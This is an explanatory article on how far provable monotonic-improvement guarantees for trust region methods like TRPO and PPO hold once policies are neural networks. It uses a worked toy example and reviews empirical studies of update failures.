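# How often provable guarantees in deep reinforcement learning survive function approximation

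## What a guarantee in reinforcement learning promises, and what a neural network changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network inside the agent. The network receives a description of the situation and returns either a choice of action or an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Researchers have used this method to train simulated robots to walk and agents to play Atari games from the screen image. They have also proved theorems about some of the algorithms. Some theorems guarantee that no update makes the agent worse. Others guarantee that the agent stays close to a safety limit throughout learning, which matters for a robot arm working near people. In practice, however, people run a program that trains a network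 on limited data, and it is an open question how much of a theorem still holds for that program.

### States, policies, returns and advantages

A reinforcement learning problem has states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and actions, which move it from state to state and earn rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

An imaginary delivery robot starts at a junction with a parcel. It can take the corridor, which always works and earns a reward of 1, or turn onto the ramp, which earns nothing yet but puts the robot in a new state. On the ramp it can go slowly, deliver the parcel to a better address and earn 2, or hurry, drop the parcel and earn 0. Then the trip is over.

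The return is the total reward of a trip, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. With γ = 0.9, the 2 that the robot earns one step later counts as 1.8. Suppose the current policy takes the ramp one time in ten and always goes slowly on it. Its expected return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.08. The value of a state is the expected return from there on, so the junction's value is also 1.08. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state, if the agent follows the policy afterwards. At the junction, the ramp's advantage is 1.8 − 1.08 = 0.72.

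Now suppose that an update produces a new policy, one that likes the ramp much better but has become careless on it.

| State | Action | Old policy | New policy | Advantage under the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | corridor | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Junction | ramp | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.72 |
| On the ramp | go slowly | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| On the ramp | hurry | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |

### The performance difference identity

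Most improvement guarantees start from one equation. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it as a lemma, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it back further, to Howard in 1960. In the form that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use, it reads:

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ ρ′(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) A(s, a)

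Here π is the old policy, π′ the new one, and J the expected return. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, measured under the old policy. The inner sum averages these advantages with the new policy's probabilities, so it tells whether the new policy's choices in that state are better or worse than the old ones. The weight ρ′(s) counts how often the new policy visits the state, with later visits discounted. (Other papers turn the counts into a probability distribution and put a factor 1/(1 − γ) in front. It comes to the same.)

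For the robot, the junction contributes 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × (−0.08) = 0.64. The average advantage on the ramp is −1. The new policy reaches the ramp nine times in ten, one step after the junction, so the ramp's weight is 0.81. The total is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17, so the new policy is worse than the old one.

The identity is exact for any two policies, but it uses ρ′, which describes how often the new policy visits each state. Those frequencies are unknown until the new policy is run, and a guarantee is supposed to establish beforehand that running it is acceptable. The available data come from the old policy, so the obvious repair is to use the old policy's visits instead. This gives the surrogate objective, an estimate of the improvement that needs only old data. The old policy is on the ramp one time in ten, for a weight of 0.09, so the surrogate is 0.64 − 0.09 = +0.55. The update actually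 loses 0.17, and the surrogate misses this because the old policy rarely visited the ramp, where the new policy does worse. Kakade and Langford described a "measure mismatch" of this general kind, and *APPO* (2026), a recent algorithm whose proof begins from the same identity, has an error term named "occupancy mismatch".

Trust region theory deals with the unknown ρ′ by keeping the new policy near the old one. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that similar policies lead to similar state distributions, so the old policy's values are a good guide to the new policy's performance. Kakade and Langford kept the policies close by mixing them, following the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. If the robot does this, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.55α, and the true change is 0.55α − 0.72α². When α is small, the squared term has little effect. The robot gains from any step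 up to about α = 0.76, and gains most at about 0.38. A trust region is the set of new policies close enough to the old one for the surrogate to be reliable, and the theory specifies how close they must be.

### Two measures of distance between policies

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the new one with 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, because one tenth of the probability has moved from the second action to the first.

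Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities. From the old policy to the new it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. In the opposite direction it is 0.0201, so the order of the policies matters slightly. The rarity of an action can matter much more. A policy that goes from 0.11 and 0.89 to 0.01 and 0.99 also moves a tenth of its probability, but the KL divergence is 0.17, about eight times as large, because an uncommon action has almost disappeared.

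Pinsker's inequality guarantees that total variation is at most √(KL/2). In the first example, this bound is 0.101 and the actual total variation is 0.1. Theorems tend to be naturally stated in terms of total variation, while trust region algorithms limit KL divergence. The inequality lets a proof turn a limit on KL divergence into a limit on total variation.

Small differences between policies add up over a long task. Suppose that two policies differ by no more than 0.01 in total variation in every state. If they share random numbers, they can be made to choose the same action at least 99% of the time when they are in the same state. Over 100 steps, the chance that they choose different actions at least once can still reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Schulman and colleagues base one of their proofs on this pairing. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) bounds the shift in state visits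 using the average distance between the policies, which is easier to estimate from data than the largest distance in any state.

### From a table to a network

If there are few enough states, a program can store the policy in a table with a separate row for each state. Raising the probability of choosing the ramp in the junction's row then leaves the ramp's row unchanged. If the robot's update had changed only the junction's row, the loss on the ramp would have been zero and the full 0.64 would have been gain. The careless new policy therefore looks contrived when the policy is stored in a table.

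Function approximation means representing a policy or a value function with a parameterized model instead of a table, so all states share the same parameters. In a neural network, an update meant for one state ordinarily changes weights that also affect the output for other states. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls this influence interference when it is excessive, and notes that it can make learning unstable. Sharing parameters also lets a network handle states it has never encountered, so the sharing can't simply be removed.

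Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how far the influence of one update spreads. They studied DQN, an agent that learns a value for each action in an Atari game and takes the action with the highest value. After a single update, computed from 32 recorded steps of play, the preferred action changed in roughly 10% of all states. They also asked more than fifty practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. An exact tabular method on a toy game, Catch, changed about as much over its entire run as DQN does in one update. Replacing the deep network with a linear model drastically reduced the change.

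The 10% figure may not apply to every algorithm. DQN switches completely from one action to another when their estimated values cross, while a policy that stores probabilities can change more gradually. Schaul and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also report a preliminary result that suggests high churn in some agents with a separate policy network. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines and analyses churn for both policy and value networks. Churn is also not always harmful. On Pong, the agent kept changing its preferred action in about 5% of states per update long after its score had levelled off.

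A network also introduces errors into the agent's value estimates. A program can compute the values in a small table exactly, but a network has to fit them. Kakade and Langford quote a standard result that if the estimates are off by at most ε in any state, and the agent then takes whichever action looks best, the value of its policy can fall by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 198ε. An error of 1% of the range of possible values therefore permits a loss of almost twice that range, which is more than any policy could lose, so the bound guarantees nothing.

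In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) point out that policy iteration, the textbook method of alternately evaluating a policy and improving it, loses its guarantee of steady improvement even with a linear model. They argue that cautious updates do not restore it, because the guarantees for cautious methods assume accurate values for every state and action. They propose a different way of estimating values and prove that the estimates never fall and never exceed the true values, even under function approximation. The policy may get worse for a while, but its true value cannot drop below the current estimate. This guarantee is weaker than the tabular one but still useful.

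Sampling introduces further error, because the sums in the identity run over all states and a program replaces them with averages over perhaps a few thousand samples. Kakade and Langford give a formula for the number of trial runs needed to estimate a candidate policy's average advantage accurately. With two actions, about 295,000 runs are needed for 95% confidence that the error is at most 1% of the maximum reward. With five thousand runs, the error bound rises to about 8%, and the gain from a modest update can easily be smaller than that. The formula assumes worst-case noise, so real estimates are often better, but the assurance that they are better comes from experience with similar problems rather than from the theorem.

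### What the theorems cover

The theorems still hold for neural networks. Schulman and colleagues extended the mixture result to any pair of stochastic policies, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes its method, which adds limits on cost, as working for arbitrary policy classes, "including neural networks". This is correct for the bounds behind the method, which compare the action probabilities of two policies state by state. The bounds don't depend on how a computer stores those probabilities, and a network with fixed weights is a policy like any other. Interference may well move the new policy further from the old one than intended, but the bound remains true at that larger distance.

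The guarantee is usually lost in the step from the bound to the algorithm that people run. The bound suggests an update rule that raises the surrogate while penalizing distance. The rule needs exact advantages and a penalty heavy enough for the worst case. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty from their theory would make the steps very small, so they limited the distance instead, averaged it over states, and estimated everything from samples. Achiam and colleagues replaced their guaranteed update for the same reason. Each substitution is sensible but takes the algorithm further from the one the theorem covers.

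One can ask three separate questions about a guarantee, and they serve as tests of whether it has survived:

1. Does the theorem cover the algorithm that people ran?
2. Is its bound informative at the settings they used?
3. Did the promised behaviour appear?

Whether a theorem covers an algorithm, whether its bound is informative, and whether the promised behaviour appears are separate questions. Suppose a neural network controls the heating of an office building, and a theorem guarantees that if an update moves no more than 1% of the action probability in any state, the expected daily bill rises by at most $400. The controller distinguishes 500 states, and the engineers check all of them after each update, so the theorem applies. But heating the building cannot cost more than $250 a day, even with all the boilers at full power. The bound is therefore vacuous, meaning true but too loose to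 exclude any possible outcome. Over a winter of 200 updates, the bill never rises by more than $3 from one update to the next, so the promised behaviour appears, but the theorem does not explain it. If the engineers then add sensors until there are millions of states, and check only an average over a sample, the theorem no longer covers what they do, though the bill may well stay as steady as before.

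The robot example shows why a method can work beyond the range where it is proven to. For the policies in the table, Kakade and Langford's bound for mixture steps guarantees improvement only for α below about 0.003, but the robot gains from every step up to 0.76. By their account, a two-state problem meets the bound exactly, so the gap is not a mathematical error. The bound has to hold for tasks in which one wrong turn lowers the reward for many steps, whereas the robot's trip ends after two. Real tasks are often easier than the worst case, and an algorithm that breaks the theorem's conditions can still improve at nearly every update. Schulman and colleagues report that their practical algorithm "tends to give monotonic improvement" despite approximations that depart from the theory. This experimental finding supports confidence on tasks and settings like those they tried, while a theorem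 whose conditions held would also cover tasks that nobody had tried.

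## TRPO and the promise that every update improves the policy

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is the best-known attempt to extend the theory of small policy changes to neural networks. Schulman and colleagues proved that an idealized algorithm never lowers the expected return, but its steps are too small to be useful. They replaced five parts of that algorithm to create TRPO, then used it to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk.

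### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares any two policies, π and π′:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − C · KLmax(π, π′), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

L(π′) is the surrogate objective, the gain predicted using the states the old policy visits. KLmax is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

The right-hand side works as a score for candidate policies. The old policy scores zero, because its advantages average to zero in every state and its distance from itself is zero. The highest-scoring policy therefore scores at least zero, and the theorem guarantees that its return is no lower than the old policy's. Repeating the procedure gives monotonic improvement, the property that no update lowers the expected return. Optimization theorists call this kind of scheme minorization–maximization. Each update maximizes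 the sum of the old return and the score, which never exceeds the true return and equals it at the current policy.

The main proof pairs the two policies through shared random numbers. If their total variation is at most α in every state, the paired policies disagree on at most a fraction α of their choices. A disagreement swaps one action's advantage for another's, a change of at most 2ε, so the new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2αε in size. Until the first disagreement both policies pass through the same states, and the surrogate makes no error. The chance that they have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and in those cases the surrogate can be wrong about step t by at most 4αε. Adding up these errors over all steps, with discounting, gives

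4εγα² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γα)),

which Schulman and colleagues round up to 4εγα²/(1 − γ)². Since α² is never larger than the KL divergence, the theorem follows.

The α² appears because the surrogate goes wrong only when the new policy disagrees with the old one twice, first in a way that leads it to an unfamiliar state and then again in that state. The two factors of 1/(1 − γ) reflect the length of the task. At γ = 0.99 the agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead, so it has about 100 chances to diverge from the old policy and about 100 further steps over which the effects can add up.

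Extending Kakade and Langford's mixture bound to arbitrary policies doubled its constant and changed ε from the largest average advantage in any state to the largest advantage of any single action. For the delivery robot, these changes lower the largest certified mixture step from about α = 0.003 to about 0.0012.

### Five substitutions

Schulman and colleagues wanted to allow longer steps but found a smaller penalty coefficient hard to choose reliably, so they replaced the penalty with a limit δ on the KL divergence. They used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. Replacing the penalty alone breaks the argument for monotonic improvement. The best policy inside the limit still has a surrogate of at least zero, but nothing ensures that it exceeds the penalty, so the score may be negative.

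Limiting the divergence in every state would also require one constraint per state, which is impractical for a large problem, so TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits. This average can be 0.01 even if the divergence is 1 in one of every hundred visited states and zero in the rest. A divergence of 1 can mean that an action the old policy was certain to take now has a probability of only 37%. Schulman and colleagues tested the use of the average on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, by comparing it with a version that limits the maximum divergence. That version learned somewhat more slowly but behaved similarly. Cart-pole was the only task on which the maximum was tractable, and the policy there was linear with six parameters, so the comparison provides little evidence about neural networks.

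The theorem also assumes exact advantages, but TRPO estimates everything from recorded experience. It runs the old policy, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and weights each action by its probability ratio (the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's). A variant called "vine" returns to selected states and tries several actions from each. Its estimates are much less noisy, but it needs a simulator that can restart from any state.

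The original proof leaves out estimation error. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* contains a version that includes it, where errors in the advantages increase the penalty in proportion to how far the policy moves. At γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.01, an advantage error of up to c can increase the penalty by as much as 14c. At these settings the surrogate cannot exceed about 14ε, where ε is the largest true advantage, as shown below. Errors as large as ε could therefore cancel the whole predicted gain.

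To find the update, TRPO approximates the surrogate by a straight line and the average KL divergence by a quadratic. If x is the change in the network's parameters, the program solves

maximize gᵀx subject to ½ xᵀFx ≤ δ.

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the estimated surrogate rises fastest. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters move. The solution points along F⁻¹g. F has about 67 million entries for the walking robot's 8,206 parameters, so the program never builds the full matrix. It approximates F⁻¹g with ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method and can estimate F from a tenth of the data to save time.

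A line search then corrects some of the errors these approximations introduce. It starts with the longest step that the quadratic approximation allows and shortens it until the estimated surrogate has improved and the estimated average KL divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy. But the line search checks the surrogate rather than the new policy's return, and the surrogate leaves out the change in state visits that the theorem's penalty covers.

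### The bound at γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01

TRPO therefore fails the first test, because the theorem does not cover the algorithm that people run. The bound might still be informative if an update happened to satisfy its conditions. We can generously assume that all estimates are exact and that the KL divergence is 0.01 in every state, so that the maximum equals the average.

The penalty is then 4 × 0.99 × 0.01/(0.01)² = 396ε. To certify an improvement, the surrogate would have to be larger than that. The most it can gain comes from moving probability from actions with advantage −ε to actions with advantage +ε, which earns 2ε per unit of probability moved. Pinsker's inequality limits the probability moved to √(δ/2), or about 0.071 per state, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The surrogate is therefore at most

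√(2δ) ε/(1 − γ) ≈ 14ε.

Even in the most favourable problem, the theorem guarantees only that the return falls by no more than 396ε − 14ε = 382ε. The performance difference identity already limits the loss from any update to 100ε, because each of the 100 discounted visits lowers the return by at most ε, so the theorem's bound is vacuous at these settings.

A smaller limit would make certification possible. The surrogate can exceed the penalty only if

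√(2δ) ε/(1 − γ) > 4εγδ/(1 − γ)², which means δ < (1 − γ)²/(8γ²).

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than the limit used in the experiments. The length of an update grows with the square root of δ, so updates at the smaller limit would be about 28 times shorter. The hopping robot learned from 200 updates of a million simulation steps each. Covering the same distance with updates short enough to be certified would take at least 5,600 updates and 5.6 billion simulation steps, even if every update pointed the same way.

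The discount factor γ causes most of this. A limit of 0.01 can be certified only when γ is below about 0.78, which is so low that rewards more than four or five steps ahead hardly count. The problem is worse for language models that write long answers.

Some of the bound's looseness is avoidable. Schulman and colleagues used α² ≤ KL, but Pinsker's inequality gives α² ≤ KL/2, which halves the penalty and raises the largest usable limit fourfold, to about 0.00005. The final rounding step in the proof loosens the bound even more. Without that rounding, and with Pinsker's inequality, the penalty at δ = 0.01 drops to about 25ε. This is comparable to the possible gain of 14ε but still larger, and certification remains impossible above a limit of about 0.0002.

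Achiam and colleagues attacked a different weakness, the maximum over states. Their bound on the return is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L(π′) − (2γε′/(1 − γ)²) · (average total variation),

where the average runs over the states that the old policy visits. It may seem surprising that an average is enough, since the new policy could behave terribly in states that the old one hardly ever saw. To reach those states more often, however, the new policy must first act differently somewhere familiar, and the average registers that. The terrible behaviour itself goes into ε′, the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state, counted without its sign. A program that has data only from familiar states cannot measure ε′ directly.

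With δ = 0.01, the penalty in this bound is 1,400ε′. The surrogate is at most 100ε′, because the average advantage is at most ε′ on each of 100 discounted visits. The bound can certify improvement only if the average total variation is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005, which Pinsker's inequality guarantees for KL limits up to (1 − γ)²/(2γ²), about 0.00005. The TRPO theorem with Pinsker's inequality gives the same KL limit, so averaging does not allow a larger certified step in the best case. The advantage of averaging is that the bound then applies to the average KL divergence, which is what TRPO actually limits.

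| Bound | Largest possible surrogate at δ = 0.01 | Penalty at δ = 0.01 | Largest KL limit that could certify improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO theorem as published | 14ε | 396ε | 0.000013 |
| TRPO theorem with Pinsker's inequality | 14ε | 198ε | 0.00005 |
| The same, without the final rounding | 14ε | 25ε | 0.0002 |
| Average-divergence bound | 100ε′ | 1,400ε′ | 0.00005 |

Achiam and colleagues also proved that a trust region update lowers the return by at most √(2δ)γε′/(1 − γ)². They present this as a tighter connection between theory and practice, and it is, because it covers an update that limits the average KL divergence and has no penalty. At TRPO's settings, though, the bound is 1,400ε′, and no update can lower the return by more than 100ε′ anyway. The bound is informative only when the KL limit is below the same value of 0.00005.

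### Why the practical step is as long as possible

In the theorem's lower bound, the gain grows in proportion to the probability that an update moves between actions, but the penalty grows with its square, so the best step is small. In the most favourable problem at γ = 0.99, that step has a KL divergence of about 0.000003 and guarantees an improvement of about ε/8.

TRPO maximizes a linear surrogate, which keeps rising along the update direction, so the solution always lies on the edge of the trust region, as Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) point out in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*. The step formula also divides out the size of the gradient, so a strong gradient and a very weak one produce steps with the same approximate KL divergence, δ. If the gradient is mostly sampling noise, TRPO still takes a full-length step in a largely arbitrary direction unless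 the line search shortens it. The line search detects noise poorly when it reuses the samples that produced the direction.

The justification for TRPO's long steps is experimental. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, an older method that uses the same direction but a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit. They tried step sizes for the older method in factors of three and kept the best. It did well on cart-pole and swimming but never learned to hop or walk forward, while TRPO solved all four tasks. This shows that TRPO chooses step sizes well, but it is much weaker evidence for monotonic improvement, because the published learning curves are averages over five runs, which can hide a drop in one run. On the Atari games, they ran each variant only once per game.

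### The surrogate and the true reward with 2,000 samples

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018, revised 2020), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues examined the updates of TRPO and PPO on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a simpler successor to TRPO that clips probability ratios instead of limiting KL divergence. They first tuned both algorithms by searching over settings, which gave TRPO KL limits of 0.04 for the walker, 0.07 for the humanoid and 0.13 for the hopper. These are 4 to 13 times the limit in the original TRPO experiments, and thousands of times the largest limit that the published theorem could certify.

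Ilyas and colleagues' implementations computed each update from 2,048 steps of experience. To judge the resulting gradients on the humanoid task, they froze the policy at several points in training, approximated the true gradient from ten million steps, and measured the angle between this reference and estimates from smaller samples. At around 2,000 steps, the estimates correlated poorly with the reference, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The correlation worsened as training went on and on harder tasks. The agents still kept improving, so even a poor estimate must usually contain some useful signal.

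TRPO and PPO train a second network to predict the return from each state, and use its predictions to compute advantages. This network fitted its training targets well, including on data it had not seen. But those targets came partly from the network's own earlier predictions, and its values were off by about 50% compared with the returns the agent actually obtained. The values were still very useful, since agents trained without a value network earned almost ten times less reward. But an error of this size is serious for the theorem, because errors in the advantages enter the penalty directly.

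Ilyas and colleagues then compared the surrogate with the true reward by moving the policy along the update direction and using a million steps to estimate the reward at each point. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, with the usual sample size, the researchers often found directions in which the surrogate rose and the true reward fell. The delivery robot had a similar problem, but here sampling error contributes along with the shift in state visits.

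When the updates were computed from several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely. Much of TRPO's problem therefore seems to come from using sampled quantities in place of exact ones, and the trust region works better once the estimates are good. PPO's update direction, however, still consistently led to lower true reward, even though the larger sample estimated the gradient fairly well.

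Sample size also helps reconcile these findings with the original report of near-monotonic improvement. Schulman and colleagues used a million simulation steps per update for the hopper and the walker, almost 500 times as many as Ilyas and colleagues. The later experiments tested the algorithm as people used it in 2018, with much less data and larger KL limits than the original, and with small networks of two 64-unit layers. The comparison consists of plots around selected policies, so it shows that the surrogate can rise when the return does not, but not how many updates lower the return.

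### How often a single update lowers the return

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, came closer to such a count. They measured PPO and two algorithms that learn from a store of past experience, TD3 and SAC, but not TRPO. For each algorithm they trained 20 agents per task on simulated robots and saved each agent at ten points, for a total of 200 policies per algorithm. From every saved policy they made 1,000 separate updates, each with different data, and measured the return after each one. This gave a distribution of the returns that one more update could produce.

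An update counted as a failure if the return fell below half the most common return. For many policies, up to roughly 10% of updates failed. Others with a similar average return almost never had a failed update, so the learning curve alone would not be enough to identify the fragile policies. In one SAC case, the fragile hopper had a curved gait that was sometimes faster, and the stable one hopped upright.

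Rahn and colleagues found that the failures were sudden. They compared the step-by-step rewards of pairs of policies, one successful and one failing, that TD3 had produced from the same starting point. In nearly all pairs, the two policies earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. The walker fell over, which ended the episode. The half-cheetah, a running robot whose episodes do not end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered. The (1 − γ)² in the theorem guards against this kind of task. The worst case overstates the harm from an average update, but something like it does occur in walking robots.

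This measurement differs from the quantity in the theorem, which is the expected return of a policy that chooses actions at random from a distribution. Rahn and colleagues switched the randomness off, always started from the same reference state, and recorded the return of that single run. A policy with some randomness averages over many nearby runs, which can smooth out a sharp drop in return that a deterministic policy either hits or misses. With continuous actions, two deterministic policies that differ even slightly in a state also have a total variation of 1 there, the largest possible value, so a trust region bound is uninformative. The 10% figure describes the reliability of a robot running the policy without exploration noise, not the rate at which updates violate monotonic improvement in the theorem's sense.

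The fragility also appears in other tasks and with other kinds of training. On four Atari games, PPO's returns usually varied considerably after a single update, though the distributions often lacked the long lower tail seen in the walking tasks. Rahn and colleagues also trained networks only to imitate TD3 policies, and these failed about as often as the originals. The reinforcement learning update therefore can't be the only cause, and a better surrogate might not remove the fragility.

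A proposed remedy tests each update before accepting it. The program samples many further updates from the new policy and runs the resulting policies. It rejects the change if the average of the worst returns has clearly fallen. Over 40 gradient steps, this reduced the probability of failure more than ordinary TD3 training did. Each update requires many test runs, and failures during those runs must be harmless, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard on a physical robot.

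Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, asked whether limiting the size of an update protects an agent from such drops. They compared PPO with A2C, a policy gradient method that has no trust region or clipping. They estimated gradients from a million steps and searched along them for "cliffs", where the expected reward stays level or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply. They picked 12 saved policies near cliffs and 12 away from them, trained each for another 2,048 steps, and averaged the reward over 1,000 episodes before and after. They repeated this ten times for each policy, with eight combinations of learning rate and batch setting.

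Near cliffs, A2C lost reward in all eight combinations, by between 0.3% and 8.5% on average. Away from cliffs, it gained up to 4.4% and lost reward in only one combination. PPO's average change near cliffs was between −0.2% and +0.1%. Sullivan and colleagues read this as support for the usual explanation of PPO's success, that it avoids steps into bad regions. But PPO's reward also moved by at most 0.4% in either direction away from cliffs, so it missed A2C's gains as well as its losses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PPO avoided those losses by choosing its steps well or only by taking very small ones.

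The percentages can't serve as a failure rate either, because Sullivan and colleagues deliberately chose policies near cliffs and raised the learning rate as high as 0.5 to make sure the agents reached the edge. They said they aimed to show that cliffs can harm training, "whether or not it commonly occurs in practice". However, they measured the average reward over many episodes, which is closer to the theorem's expected return than the reward from a single deterministic run.

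In *Moments Matter* (2026), Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer revisited the distribution of returns after one update and looked for a way to narrow it with less computation. They trained PPO on four simulated robots with ten random seeds. The standard deviation of the return after a further update was 106 for the four-legged ant, 234 for the hopper, 265 for the half-cheetah and 799 for the walker. These figures include updates that raised the return as well as ones that lowered it, and the reward scales differ between tasks.

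They explain this through the value network, arguing that the agent has some warning of an unstable region if the network's predictions vary where the real returns vary. The correlation between the two was 0.74 for the half-cheetah but only 0.20 for the walker. They replaced the value network with one that predicts a whole distribution of returns, and lowered the advantage in states where this distribution had unusually heavy tails. This cut the walker's standard deviation from 799 to 196 and the hopper's from 234 to 58, at comparable average returns. Predicting the distribution without the penalty made the walker less stable, with a standard deviation of 1,246.

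The method also reduced the spread for the ant, but raised it for the half-cheetah from 265 to 413. Jabs and colleagues take this as confirmation that ordinary PPO is already stable where the value network tracks the returns. This is still a hypothesis, because there were four tasks and only one showed a strong correlation. They leave a formal theory to future work.

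## PPO, clipping and the ablation studies

PPO is one of the most widely used policy gradient algorithms. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler successor to TRPO, designed to keep TRPO's reliability. TRPO needs a special solver for each step and doesn't work with networks that contain random noise or share parameters between the policy and the value function. PPO replaces TRPO's KL limit with an objective that restrains policy changes. An ordinary gradient optimizer can maximize this objective in several passes, called epochs, over the same batch of data.

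### The clipped objective

For each recorded action, let r be the probability ratio and A the estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the batch average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A ).

The clip function leaves r alone inside the interval and moves it to the nearest end otherwise. The clip width c is usually 0.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Here is one sample, first with an advantage of +2 and then with −2:

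| Advantage | Ratio r | r·A | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | raises the probability |
| +2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | lowers the probability |

The gradient is zero once the probability has moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours. At a ratio of 1.4 and an advantage of +2, the objective stays at 2.4 even if the probability rises further. If the probability has moved the wrong way, clipping doesn't reduce the gradient, so the update can still correct the mistake.

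### Why clipping does not bound the ratio

When PPO starts on a new batch, every probability ratio equals 1, because the policy is still the one that collected the data. The clip therefore has no effect on the first gradient step, whose length depends on the learning rate and on how steep the surrogate is. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that such steps can take the policy arbitrarily far. If the clip limit is 1.2 and the first step takes the ratio of a sample with positive advantage to 1.4, that sample's gradient becomes zero and cannot pull the ratio back. A KL penalty could, because it keeps growing as the policy moves away from the old one.

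Other samples may push the ratio further outside the clipping range. At the delivery robot's junction, the old policy takes the ramp with probability 0.1 (advantage +0.72) and the corridor with probability 0.9 (advantage −0.08). The ramp samples stop contributing to the gradient once the ramp's probability reaches 0.12, but the corridor samples keep lowering the corridor's probability until it has fallen by a fifth, to 0.72. By then the ramp's probability is 0.28 and its ratio is 2.8. The KL divergence is about 0.098, nearly ten times the limit in the original TRPO experiments. The policy here is a table and the advantages are exact, so neither a network nor noise causes this.

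The robot example also shows that a policy can maximize the clipped objective while lowering the return. The old policy always goes slowly on the ramp, and this action has an advantage of zero, so samples from the ramp add nothing to the objective, whatever the new policy does there. The careless policy lowers the return by 0.17 but scores 0.029, the highest possible score, compared with 0 for the old policy.

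Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved a general result about the first problem. If the gradient of the whole batch points even partly in the direction that moves a clipped ratio outward, a small enough step moves that ratio further out. In a million samples from benchmark tasks, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios exceeded 4. Optimizers with momentum can add to the problem because they carry earlier gradients forward.

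They also proved that the KL divergence could be unbounded even if the sampled action's probability ratio stayed inside the clipping interval. Suppose a policy has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the data contain only the first action. An update to 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001 leaves the sampled ratio at exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 1.8. Their modified method uses the KL divergence to check whether the policy has left the trust region and, if it has, reverses the gradient to bring it back. They report better scores and faster learning than PPO.

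Even if clipping kept the ratio r of every action in every state between 0.8 and 1.2, it would only limit the total variation between the old and new policies to 0.1. This is because total variation is half the average of |r − 1| under the old policy, an identity that *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) uses to relate clipping to trust regions. At γ = 0.99, the average-divergence bound of Achiam and colleagues can certify an improvement only if the average total variation is below about 0.005. To ensure that, clipping would have to keep every ratio between about 0.99 and 1.01.

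### Experiments in place of a theorem

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues proposed clipping in PPO as a substitute for TRPO's constraint. Their introduction describes the clipped objective as a lower bound on "the performance of the policy", but the formula supports only their later description of it as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. The surrogate can itself overestimate the policy's performance. The paper proves no theorem about PPO, so it provides no guarantee that could survive function approximation. Other researchers have since proved convergence theorems for versions of PPO.

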